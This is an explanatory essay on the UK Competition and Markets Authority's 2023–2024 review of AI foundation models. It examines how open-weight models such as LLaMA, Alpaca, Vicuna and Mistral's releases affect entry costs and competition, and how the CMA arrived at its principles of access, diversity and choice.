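# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's review of foundation models and the role of open models

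## The CMA's review and what it meant by an open model

In 2023 and 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition and consumer regulator, reviewed the market for foundation models. A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of data that people can adapt to many tasks. Image generators and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them and either uses the model in-house or sells access to it as a service.

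The CMA concluded that open models help prevent a few large firms from dominating the foundation model market, and it included that view in its principles for the industry. Open models are valuable to competitors in large part because nobody controls what happens to a downloaded copy. That lack of control is also the main safety argument for restricting release, but the CMA had no authority to rule on that question.

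### What the CMA could decide

The CMA is a government department that works independently of ministers and has a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the review's initial report, lists the CMA's powers. It can fine firms for anti-competitive agreements and conduct. It can examine mergers above certain thresholds and block those that would substantially lessen competition, or attach conditions to them. It can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies. It enforces consumer law too, though in 2023 it still had to take each case to court. A bill then before Parliament, which became law in 2024, allowed it to decide consumer cases itself and to set conduct rules for firms with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital activity. These powers concern how firms treat their rivals and customers, and do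 not cover whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

A White Paper of March 2023 prompted the review. In it, the government chose to regulate AI through existing authorities and laws, and asked regulators to apply five principles within their own remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Competition is not among the five, and the CMA set out to determine for itself which principles should guide the market.

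The CMA also had its own reason for reviewing foundation models early, while new companies were still emerging. In the foreword to the launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), its chief executive Sarah Cardell and its chair Marcus Bokkerink recalled that the internet and the smartphone had brought a burst of new companies, but that market power then became concentrated in fewer firms where nobody had secured the conditions for competition.

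The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023, took submissions until 2 June and heard from more than 70 developers, businesses, academics and consumer and industry organisations. On 18 September it published the initial report with proposed principles. It then consulted again in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, including at a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society. It published its final principles in an update paper on 11 April 2024 and the supporting evidence in a technical update report on 16 April. The CMA states on the web page for its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) review that it continues to monitor AI markets and may publish further updates.

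The principles, which include access, diversity and choice, are non-binding guidance. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) only urges firms to align their business practices with them. Ignoring a principle is not itself illegal, but the same conduct might break competition or consumer law, which the CMA can enforce.

The review also made no formal finding about the market. The CMA used the word "market" in its ordinary sense and did not define one in the legal sense. It could not find systematic figures on usage or revenue that would have shown which models led. It had firm views about the power of large technology companies in older digital markets, but for foundation models it described how the market might develop.

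The CMA left safety largely to others. It announced at the launch that it would not focus on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) or on wider problems of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. It also left copyright, privacy and effects on jobs to government and other regulators. In a few paragraphs of its initial report, the CMA conceded that competition might not produce enough investment in safety and that open models might be easier for fraudsters to use. It thought regulation might be needed to find the right balance, but did not propose a balance itself. By April 2024 the CMA had gone a little further. It still described safety as outside its direct remit and declined to judge the safety case for restricting open models, but it asked that policy interventions of any kind not come at the expense of diversity and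 choice.

### From chip to chatbot

The CMA bases its reasoning on the value chain, the stages from chips, data and cloud computing to the products people use. My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat added to its messaging app in 2023, is a convenient example because several companies contributed to it.

The chain starts with accelerator chips, which carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia was the main supplier. Microsoft ran data centres full of these chips and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under a multibillion-dollar partnership. OpenAI used the computing power for pre-training, which gradually adjusts a model's weights using hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data. The CMA cited estimates that pre-training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 takes 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips and costs about $1.3 million in computing. The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on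 a smaller set of data to change or specialise the model's behaviour. OpenAI kept the weights of its models and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive a reply, usually at a price based on the amount of text. Snapchat used OpenAI's technology to offer its users a chatbot.

Suppose OpenAI doubled its price. If Snapchat had no alternative, OpenAI would have market power, the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. If Snapchat could turn to another developer, or download an open model and run it on rented chips, OpenAI would risk losing the customer. Each of these alternatives is a competitive constraint, meaning a rival product that limits what OpenAI can charge or how badly it can treat the people who depend on it. Snapchat doesn't have to switch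 for the constraint to work, as long as OpenAI believes it would.

The number of alternatives depends on barriers to entry, the costs and restrictions that keep new firms from competing with established ones. A newcomer that wants to train its own model needs chips, data, scarce engineers and capital. The $1.3 million for GPT-3 covers one training run and no salaries, and the cost rises steeply with size. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with about three times as many weights, cost an estimated $100 million in computing. An open model lowers this barrier because a firm can start from finished weights and skip pre-training. The CMA based this argument largely on Meta's LLaMA.

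Vertical integration means that one firm operates at several stages of the chain. Google was the fullest example in 2023. It designed its own AI chips, ran its own cloud, trained its own model, PaLM 2, and used that model in its chatbot, Bard. Microsoft came close. It owned a cloud and products such as Bing and Office, but got the model from its partner. The CMA treated such long partnerships as an alternative to integration and watched both for the same reason. A firm that sells computing power to developers while competing with them has a motive to serve them badly or refuse to serve them, a practice competition lawyers call foreclosure. Such a firm may also have lower costs and bring products to market faster, so integration does not necessarily count against a firm.

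In 2024 the CMA redrew its diagram of the chain, adding hardware and separating the release of a model from its deployment in products. By then, platforms offering models from many developers had become a business of their own, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran several of the popular ones. Even an open model therefore often reaches its users through a large company's platform.

### Which models counted as open-source

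"Open-source" comes from software, where it means source code that anyone can inspect, modify and enhance. A foundation model has more parts than an ordinary program, including code, architecture, training data, weights, documentation and a licence, and a developer can publish some of these and withhold the rest. In 2023 there was no agreement on how many had to be published for a model to count as open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, was still working on one for AI. The CMA also cited a 2023 paper by David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who argued that companies often used the term more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description.

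The CMA defined an open model by two features, in a footnote to the short version of its initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The weights are generally available, and a relatively permissive licence lets people modify, extend and use the model for a variety of purposes, including commercial ones. The CMA chose these features because they are "the most directly relevant to competitive dynamics". Access to the weights lets an outsider skip the expensive training stage, and the licence determines whether the outsider may sell the result. The code and training data alone would not lower the barrier to entry, because the outsider would still have to pay to repeat the training. Someone who wanted to check a model for bias, or to find out whose writing went into it, would have listed different features, with the training data near the top.

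Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, met the CMA's definition of an open model, as it was shared freely with few limits on use. Meta's Llama 2 was open in the sense that anyone could get a copy, and it was free for most commercial purposes, but a company that put it into an app or service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a further licence from Meta. Very few companies have that many users, so the clause hardly affected start-ups, but it let Meta refuse some of the firms best able to compete with it.

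The other two models were closed in different ways. Bloomberg used BloombergGPT only inside its own financial software and licensed it to nobody. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API. Customers could build products on GPT-3 and pay for a fine-tuned version, but OpenAI kept the weights and controlled access.

The CMA applied its own definition loosely. In the full version of the initial report, published the same day as the short one, it wrote that an open-source model's licence can prohibit commercial use. In 2024 it called both the original LLaMA and Llama 2 open-source, although Meta had not licensed the original for commercial use.

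This looseness affects the figures. The initial report's table, compiled from Stanford University research, lists 160 models: 68 open, 60 closed, 31 under limited access such as an API, and one that fits no column. The CMA classified them mainly by whether the public could get the weights, so some of the 68 may not meet its own narrower definition of open-source. Only 54 of the 160 carried one of the four most common open licences, all of which permit commercial use; another 16 had custom or other terms. A new firm could probably build a business freely on fewer than 68 of the models, and the CMA added that the choice might be limited among the most capable ones.

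### The gradient of release

When the CMA consulted on its report, stakeholders raised a different objection. They said that open and closed are ends of a spectrum and that policymakers should not treat them as a binary choice. The CMA responded in 2024 by reproducing a diagram from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download.

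Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from closed to open. Only the developer can use a fully closed system. With gradual or staged access, the developer lets people in, or publishes larger versions, bit by bit. Hosted access lets outsiders use the model through an interface that the developer runs, and API access lets them build it into their own software. Downloadable access lets them download the model itself. A fully open release adds what they would need to study and rebuild it, such as the training data and code. A system's level depends on whether the developer releases the model, the components that allow further analysis of its risks, and the components that allow others to replicate it. As access becomes more open, outsiders can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over misuse.

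On this scale BloombergGPT belongs at the first level and GPT-3 at the fourth, though the CMA's two categories put them together. The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to build a chatbot. The CMA heard that a company may try out an idea with a closed model, which is ready to use, and later switch to an open one to save money, keep its flexibility or avoid depending on a developer that might withdraw the model. Other companies use both kinds at once. A regulator that divided the market into open and closed camps would miss this overlap in customers.

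Those are good reasons for the stakeholders' request, but the CMA did not say who had made it. A developer that publishes weights under a restrictive licence has an interest in a scale that gives partial credit, and without names it is hard to know how much that interest influenced the request.

Some steps on Solaiman's gradient matter more than others for competition. Up to and including API access, the developer sets the price, can change the terms and can switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take those copies back. Its remaining control over how people use them depends on the licence, which is half of the CMA's definition but is not a separate step on Solaiman's gradient. Falcon and Llama 2 could both be downloaded, for example, but only Llama 2's licence had a limit of 700 million users.

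## Meta's LLaMA and the 2023 argument that open models help new firms enter

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of text models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, under a licence that allowed research but not commercial use. In March someone leaked the weights online, and by the end of the month two groups had turned LLaMA into models that could follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna, for a few hundred dollars each. In September 2023 the CMA used these two models as its main evidence that open models help new firms enter the market.

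### Alpaca and Vicuna

A pre-trained model such as LLaMA has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers teach it to answer by fine-tuning it on examples of requests and suitable replies. People usually write or check these examples, which is slow and expensive. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed a cheaper way. The group, at Stanford University, started with 175 human-written examples and used text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on this data. The run took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100, which gives the total of $600 that the CMA quoted.

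In a blind comparison, five of the group's students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 89 times. But they were judging their own model on everyday requests, such as drafting emails and social media posts, and the group acknowledged that the test might be too small and too narrow. Alpaca also seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

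The CMA said Alpaca resulted from the LLaMA leak. Taori and colleagues instead credit Meta's release of LLaMA, and they asked Meta for guidance before publishing any of their own weights.

LMSYS, a research organisation with members at several universities, announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023. According to the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight A100 chips. It cost about $300 on spot capacity, which cloud providers sell cheaply but can take back at short notice, and would have cost about $1,000 at ordinary prices.

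LMSYS based its claim about Vicuna's quality on a small test judged by GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-4 generated 80 questions in eight categories, then read pairs of answers and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality. In a note, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The CMA repeated both the figure and the caveat.

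GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions, a gap that looks smaller when expressed as a share of total points. The original LLaMA, which was not fine-tuned for conversation, scored 513 points in its own comparison with Vicuna, or about 74% of ChatGPT's total. Those scores come from separate pairings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model could score quite well on this test and still be a poor chatbot. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and coding, where Vicuna was weak.

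### From cheap fine-tuning to lower prices

The CMA's argument starts with the cost of pre-training. Larger models with more training data tended to perform better. The CMA put the computing cost of the largest LLaMA at about $4 million, compared with $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG. It took both estimates from blog posts rather than from the developers. One of the posts was Hugging Face's *Large Language Models*, whose author was unenthusiastic about the race for size. OpenAI had reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4. The CMA concluded that smaller developers were unlikely to be able to train the largest models without significant investment. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their time, had grown two- to threefold a year for eight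 years.

A firm that starts from published weights pays only for fine-tuning, which takes far less computing and can run on a single chip. The CMA heard no complaints about access to computing for fine-tuning alone. Cheaper entry brings in more rivals, which puts more competitive pressure on established developers. Early developers also find it harder to keep a lead, because newcomers can start from work that others have paid for. As a further sign of this pressure, the CMA cited a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that open models were more cost-effective, easier to customise and subject to fewer restrictions on use.

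An entrant's estimated saving depends heavily on which figures are compared. Alpaca's $600 is less than a six-thousandth of LLaMA's $4 million, but the $4 million paid for a model about nine times Alpaca's size. Figures from LMSYS, which fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA to make Vicuna, allow a fairer comparison. Pre-training that LLaMA model took 135,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning it took eight chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, about one seven-hundredth as much. LMSYS paid roughly $1.56 per chip-hour ($300 ÷ 192), so the pre-training would have cost about $211,000 at the same price. An entrant without the weights would have needed about $211,300 of computing to build Vicuna, compared with $300 for an entrant that had them.

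Neither sum would cover the cost of a commercial product. In its footnotes, the CMA cited much higher estimates from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG): $50 million to $90 million or more to create a new cutting-edge model, and $1 million to $10 million or more to fine-tune an existing model on complex proprietary data. By these estimates, a firm that fine-tunes an existing model still saves at least 80%, though BCG's fine-tuning estimate does not depend on the model being open.

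Suppose an entrant expects 100,000 customers over the life of its model and has the same running cost per customer as the established developer. To recover its cost of entry, it must charge each customer the running cost plus at least a 100,000th of the entry cost. If the established developer charges a larger mark-up than this, newcomers have a reason to enter.

| Entrant | Cost of entry from scratch | Cost of entry from existing weights | Mark-up per customer from scratch | Mark-up per customer from existing weights |
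|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research chatbot like Vicuna, computing only | $211,300 | $300 | $2.11 | 0.3 cents |
| Commercial model, BCG's estimates | $50–90 million | $1–10 million | $500–900 | $10–100 |

The number of customers is invented, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the two mark-ups. When newcomers can use existing weights, a much smaller mark-up over the established developer's running cost is enough to make competing worthwhile.

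The cost of running a model stays the same. A model uses computing power every time it answers, and the CMA thought that firms with their own clouds, or with cloud partners, were likely to pay less for that power. If an entrant pays $5 more per customer to run its model, the established developer can raise its price by $5 without losing customers.

The calculation also assumes that customers consider the two products equally good. The CMA did not think an open model had to match the best closed one to restrain its price. A business that wants to sort customer reviews or write product descriptions may not need cutting-edge performance, and it can use a smaller model or fine-tune one for the task. But the CMA recognised that if the leading general models became good enough at many specialised tasks, specialised models would have to come closer to the cutting edge to compete with them.

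### The licence, the data and the claim about quality

Somebody still has to pay for pre-training. If ten firms each trained a model like the largest LLaMA, they would spend a total of $40 million on computing. If all ten started from Meta's weights, the total would be little more than $4 million, and Meta would have paid nearly all of it. But the ten firms would then depend on Meta having its own reasons to publish the weights.

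In March 2023 new firms faced other obstacles besides Meta's ban on commercial use. Taori and colleagues also prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, because they had not designed adequate safety measures and because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to develop competing models with text-davinci-003. The same restriction was a problem for Vicuna, whose training data came from ChatGPT. The CMA noted that Google had a similar rule and that such terms might affect the long-term viability of training models on other models' output.

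Alpaca and Vicuna were so cheap partly because a closed model had supplied their examples. This weakens the cost figures, since a firm that respected OpenAI's terms would have had to get its examples elsewhere. The Stanford group had paid less than $500 for its examples, but some stakeholders who spoke to the CMA estimated that buying such data from specialist suppliers would cost tens of millions of dollars. They thought venture-backed start-ups might be able to afford it. Volunteers had assembled a free collection, Open Assistant Conversations, but one stakeholder told the CMA that such efforts might be lagging behind the commercial suppliers.

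Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, directly challenged the claim about quality in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023. They had already used the method to build Koala, another LLaMA-based chatbot, which the CMA cited for its fine-tuning cost of $100. For the new paper, they fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on varying amounts of text from ChatGPT and tested the results in two ways.

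Paid raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT for tasks that the training examples did not cover heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its grasp of facts, and the raters often missed the difference. Adding more examples from ChatGPT barely helped, whereas using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain most by building better base models.

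The finding casts doubt on both tests behind the CMA's examples, because the Stanford students and GPT-4 also compared how good answers looked side by side. It is less of a problem for the CMA's point about specialised products, because imitation worked much better on tasks that the training examples covered. But an entrant building a general chatbot can do little to improve on the model it starts from, so it needs someone to keep publishing strong ones. The CMA had recognised this, writing that the competitiveness of cheaply fine-tuned models could depend on the continued release of high-performing pre-trained models.

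In a footnote to its discussion of Alpaca, the CMA pointed out that firms could fine-tune Falcon-40B or Llama 2 in the same way, and that both allowed commercial use. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months before the report, with an exception in its licence for very large companies. A start-up could lawfully build on either model, and Llama 2 was stronger than the original LLaMA. But neither model's licence gave it the right to train on ChatGPT's answers, and Llama 2's licence limited the use of its output to improve other language models.

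By September 2023 the CMA had shown that the technical step from a base model to a usable chatbot was cheap. But Stanford and LMSYS were research groups producing demonstrations, and neither had to win customers, support them or make a profit. Firms that do still face other barriers. *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from Meta's policy programme Open Loop, examined the position of British organisations and listed access to computing power, data and skilled labour as a challenge to both developing and using foundation models.

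### Good and bad outcomes

The CMA described a good and a bad outcome for the market without predicting either. In the good one, several independent developers compete to produce leading models, innovative firms can get what they need to enter and grow, and developers try different ways of making money, with some models open and others closed. In the bad one, only a few firms can obtain the data, chips and money to make leading models. They become powerful enough to offer only closed models, at unfair prices and on unfair terms, and have less reason to innovate.

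The CMA named four drivers that would push the market towards one outcome or the other:

- Data. Researchers had warned that developers might exhaust the stock of high-quality public text within three years. They would then depend more on data that companies own, and firms with social networks or search engines might have an advantage.
- Computing power. If useful models had to keep growing, only firms with large budgets or cloud partnerships might keep up.
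- The advantages of large technology companies and early movers. They could build a brand, learn from users' feedback and spread the cost of training over more customers.
- The survival of competitive open models as a starting point for newcomers.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright disputed much of the reasoning on data, computing power and early movers. It noted that AI developers were already buying data under non-exclusive licences, and that the CMA had not suggested that cloud companies were refusing to supply computing power. It also doubted that a famous brand would matter much when a business chose a model to build into its own product. If the firm is right, newcomers can enter the market more easily than the CMA feared and depend less on open models to do so.

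If the CMA is right, the four drivers are not independent. The supply of open models affects how competitive the market is, but in the bad outcome open models also disappear first, because firms without serious rivals have little reason to publish their weights. Open models would then be scarce when they were most needed to restore competition, so a regulator that wanted to preserve them would have to act before the market became concentrated.

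The CMA had doubts about whether developers would keep releasing open models. It was uncertain whether investors would fund models that anyone could copy, though a developer might earn money by selling software that made its open model easier to use. One prominent contributor, which the CMA did not name, intended to stop developing foundation models after releasing several small ones. The CMA also relayed a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission about "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a firm uses openness to attract business and then closes its system once customers depend on it. Even if releases continued, closed models might improve so much that fine-tuned open ones could no longer compete. The CMA also cited evidence suggesting that releases might continue, including Llama 2 and reports that OpenAI was planning an open model.

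Despite these doubts, the CMA did not ask developers to publish their weights. It wrote that it "would not expect all models to be open-source", and that the market would probably do better with a range of open and closed models at the frontier. A developer can recover the cost of training by selling access to a closed model, so a rule requiring developers to publish their weights could reduce the number of firms willing to train a leading model.

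### Safety and the proposed principles

The short version of the CMA's report has one sentence on the safety of open models, acknowledging that their unconstrained use "could raise some safety concerns". The full report lists fraud, misinformation, bias and misalignment as concerns about foundation models in general. On open models, it says that consistent safety measures and quality control are hard to maintain because contributors have varied backgrounds and expertise, and that it is difficult to monitor people who want to use the models for harm. The CMA saw a possible need for regulation here, but warned that overly burdensome rules could themselves become a barrier to entry.

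Alpaca and Vicuna illustrate the problem better than the CMA's few paragraphs do. The Stanford group put a content filter on its online demonstration and marked the output so that others could detect it. It accepted that people could get round both measures once they had the weights or had trained a similar model, and it later took the demonstration down, partly because the filter was inadequate. LMSYS also filtered what users typed into its demonstration, but it published Vicuna's weights. Downloading them spares an entrant the cost of pre-training, but it also lets anyone run the model without the filter. Taori and colleagues defended their release by arguing that the recipe was already so simple that publishing the data, code and weights would add little risk.

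On the day it published the report, the CMA announced seven principles in *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. A summary by the law firm Burness Paull, *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models*, matches the principles to the stages of the value chain, with accountability applying across all the stages.

| Stage | Principle | What the CMA proposed in 2023 |
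|---|---|---|
| All stages | Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the output that consumers receive |
| Developing models | Access | Developers can get key inputs without unnecessary restrictions |
| Developing models | Diversity | The market sustains a variety of business models, both open and closed |
| Using models in other markets | Choice | Businesses have enough options to decide how to use foundation models |
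| Using models in other markets | Flexibility | Businesses can switch between models or use several at once |
| Using models in other markets | Fair dealing | Firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct, such as favouring their own products or forcing customers to buy them together |
| Use by consumers | Transparency | Consumers and businesses learn about the risks and limits of what models generate |

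The CMA included the argument about entry in its principle of diversity, which it defined in the announcement as "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed". Its report added that open-source models help "reduce barriers to entry and expansion", as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes report on AI Foundation Models* (2024). The other principles depend less on open models. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) notes, for instance, that the continued availability of pre-trained open models would probably also support choice, because a business could use one to develop its own model in-house.

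As worded in 2023, the CMA's diversity principle did not specify a minimum number of open models or how capable they had to be. A market with one excellent closed model and dozens of weak open ones would have a diversity of business models, but by the CMA's reasoning, the weak models would limit the price of the excellent one only for customers for whom a weaker model was good enough.

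## Mistral and the 2024 principles of access, diversity and choice

Three former Google and Meta researchers, two of whom had worked on LLaMA, founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. The company published the weights of its first models that year. According to press reports, one of them, Mixtral 8x7B, performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. In February 2024 Mistral announced a more capable model, Mistral Large, but did not publish its weights. In April the CMA reported that Mistral had released its newest models, Large, Medium and Small, under paid commercial licences, and used the company as its example of how a firm might publish its early models and close its later ones.

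Since 2023, the CMA's argument had depended on developers continuing to publish strong models, so it mattered that businesses now had to pay to use the best model from Mistral, one of the best-known newcomers. Mistral still published other models openly. It released the weights of a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, in the same month as the CMA's report, and anyone could still download the earlier ones.

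### "Open first, closed later"

In its initial report, the CMA had passed on a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about "open first, closed later" tactics. *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, an FTC staff post of June 2023, had described them. While its product is open, a firm gathers a steady stream of data and grows large enough to have an advantage over smaller rivals. By the time it closes the product, customers have built their work around it and would find it expensive to leave, which is known as lock-in. Competitors that relied on the open version lose access to it.

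Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave an example in a speech to start-up founders, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024). She cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, which alleged that Meta had let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later restricted those that challenged it. A federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

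Access to published weights is harder to close off than access to a platform. Meta ran Facebook on its own computers and could cut an app off, whereas Mistral cannot recall the copies of Mixtral that people have downloaded. Mistral also cannot see what users type into a copy running on other people's hardware, so it may never receive the stream of data that the FTC described. Even a developer that receives such data may not be able to use it cheaply. One firm told the CMA that it could not currently retrain its models on users' feedback and that doing so would be very expensive.

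A developer can close the next version of an open model, but not the version it has already released. Suppose a business runs an open model whose developer now sells an improved successor. A rival sells an equally good model for £20,000 a year, and moving to it would cost the business £30,000 in new software and testing. Over the first year, the developer could charge up to £50,000 for the successor before switching to the rival became cheaper. But the business can also keep using the weights it already has, so if the improvement is worth only £15,000 a year to the business, the developer cannot charge more than that. This second limit exists only because the developer cannot switch the old model off.

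The figures are invented, but they show why the danger grows with time. An old model protects its users only while it is nearly as good as the new one. Once the improvement is worth more than £50,000, the developer can charge the full £50,000, of which £30,000 reflects the cost of switching. A newcomer building a competing product on the old weights has a similar problem, because it starts further behind with each closed release.

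A firm may also close its models because it needs revenue. Mistral had raised about $415 million from investors who expected a return, and Mixtral's licence allowed anyone to run the model and sell access to it. Amazon and IBM both offered it on their platforms. The CMA accepted that firms which develop the best models should profit from their investment, and it did not accuse Mistral of having planned the change from the start. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a start-up set out to lock customers in or later found that it needed revenue.

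Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, chose a middle course. It still let customers run its models on their own computers, but now required a membership for commercial use. The CMA described three tiers. The first was for personal use and research. The second was for professionals with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million monthly users. Larger customers needed an enterprise agreement.

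Llama 2's licence also had a limit on users, but at 700 million it affected only the largest companies. A start-up would exceed Stability AI's limits soon after its first serious round of investment. The Boston Consulting Group had estimated that fine-tuning a model for a complex commercial product costs at least $1 million, so a firm that could afford the work might already be too big for the professional tier. A newcomer can still experiment cheaply with weights published under such a licence, but the developer regains control over the price when the newcomer begins to grow.

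### The 2024 count of models

Despite these changes, the supply of open models grew quickly. Using Stanford University's catalogue, the CMA counted more than 120 foundation models released between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330. In its longer report, the CMA classed 52 of the new models as open-source and 21 as closed or limited.

Those two figures add up to 73, and the CMA did not say how developers had released the other 47 or more. Open models make up 71% of the ones it classified, but their share of all 120 could be anywhere from 43%, if the rest were closed, to 83%, if the rest were open. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the initial report, which listed 160 models in September 2023. Adding 120 to that gives 280, so the CMA had presumably added some older models to the catalogue as well.

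Even a complete count of models would be a poor measure of competition, because it gives a model with ten users the same weight as GPT-4. Open models would restrain OpenAI's prices only if customers were willing to switch to them, and one good model might be enough. The CMA had no comparable figures for use or revenue, and found it unclear how widely businesses were deploying smaller or specialised models.

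The claims about capability are more informative, though most came from the developers. GPT-4 was still widely regarded as a leading model in April 2024. Google and Anthropic claimed that their closed models beat it, while supporters of open models mostly compared them with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. This suggests that the best open models were less capable than the leading closed models but good enough for many jobs.

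Some newcomers also still built on other firms' weights, as the CMA had argued they would. The start-up Abacus.AI fine-tuned Qwen-72B, an open model from China's Alibaba, and claimed that the result outperformed GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium. If so, a firm that had not paid for pre-training had, within months, built a model that outperformed one of Mistral's new paid ones.

Small models offered another way to compete. Google designed a two-billion-weight version of its open model Gemma to run on consumers' own devices, and Stability AI released three-billion-weight models for laptops. A product that runs on the customer's device needs no cloud computing to answer questions, so for tasks a small model can handle, firms with their own clouds lose much of the advantage in running costs that the CMA had attributed to them.

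### From seven principles to six

After consulting on its seven proposed principles, the CMA merged two of them and revised the rest. A summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024), gives the final versions and notes a new emphasis on "powerful partnerships".

| Principle | Final version | Main change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
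| Access | Developers can get key inputs without undue restrictions | Partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete |
| Diversity | The market sustains a variety of models and business models, both open and closed | The CMA now also stresses types of model and ways of releasing them |
| Choice | Businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and can switch between them | Absorbs the separate principle of flexibility |
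| Fair dealing | Firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct | Firms should not use integration or partnerships to shield themselves from competition |
| Transparency | Consumers and businesses get the right information about risks and limits | Firms should make clear when a service uses a foundation model |
| Accountability | Firms at every stage take responsibility for what they control | Firms should take positive action to protect consumers |

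The access principle concerns computing power, data, expertise and funding. In 2024 large companies had the advantage in all four. According to media reports, buyers could wait up to a year for Nvidia's H100 chip, OpenAI had offered researchers pay packages of $10 million, and Apple was exploring deals worth at least $50 million for publishers' material. One firm told the CMA that these advantages reinforce each other, because the best engineers choose an employer partly for its computing resources. The advantage was smaller in data, because developers could still train on public text and the CMA found no single source that developers regarded as essential.

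The CMA's list of inputs does not include model weights, so OpenAI could follow the access principle without publishing GPT-4. Open weights still matter to access because they partly substitute for those inputs by letting a firm skip pre-training.

The diversity principle depends on access because independent developers could not exist without these inputs. It covers what kinds of models developers build, how they release them and how they earn money. The CMA wanted large and small models, general and specialised ones, and open and closed ones, so that a business would not have to pay for far more capability than it needed. It also thought developers might compete on accountability. For example, a business worried about copyright might choose an open model because its training data was well documented.

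Open models are part of this diversity, and they add to it by giving other firms a starting point. The CMA wrote that it would be concerned by a market that did not sustain a range of models, including open-source ones, "if that resulted in less choice for consumers and businesses". On that wording, losing open models would be acceptable if customers still had enough good alternatives, though the CMA did not specify how many would be enough.

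The CMA paired diversity with choice because a range of models is of little use to a customer who cannot switch between them. It merged its earlier principle of flexibility into choice because both had the same aim. Open weights support choice because a business can run a model in-house and keep using it even if the developer withdraws it from sale.

Most firms the CMA consulted had not yet switched providers, so it had little direct evidence on how hard switching was. One firm thought the costs were manageable and similar to those of changing other software. Others worried about exclusive contracts and technical obstacles. Copyright was another possible obstacle, because Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover the costs of customers sued over a model's output, and the CMA heard that some developers could not afford to do the same. People who download free weights usually get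 no such promise, so a cautious business might prefer a closed model from a large firm even if an open one worked equally well.

A start-up that wants to sell law firms a tool for drafting letters might be unable to afford to pre-train a model, but it could fine-tune Mixtral, because Mistral has published it. The start-up would still need chips to run the model, and law firms would need to be able to use the tool alongside their existing software. If Microsoft made its own assistant much easier to use in Word than any rival's, the start-up might fail even with an excellent model. If enough start-ups failed this way, fewer investors would pay for independent models, so a lack of choice would eventually reduce diversity too.

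### Three risks and a change of tone

On 11 April 2024, the day the CMA published its shorter update paper, its chief executive spoke to competition lawyers in Washington. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase on AI*, Cardell said the CMA had been "curious" when it began the work and now had "real concerns". She also conceded that competition authorities could almost certainly have responded faster to the rise of the large digital platforms.

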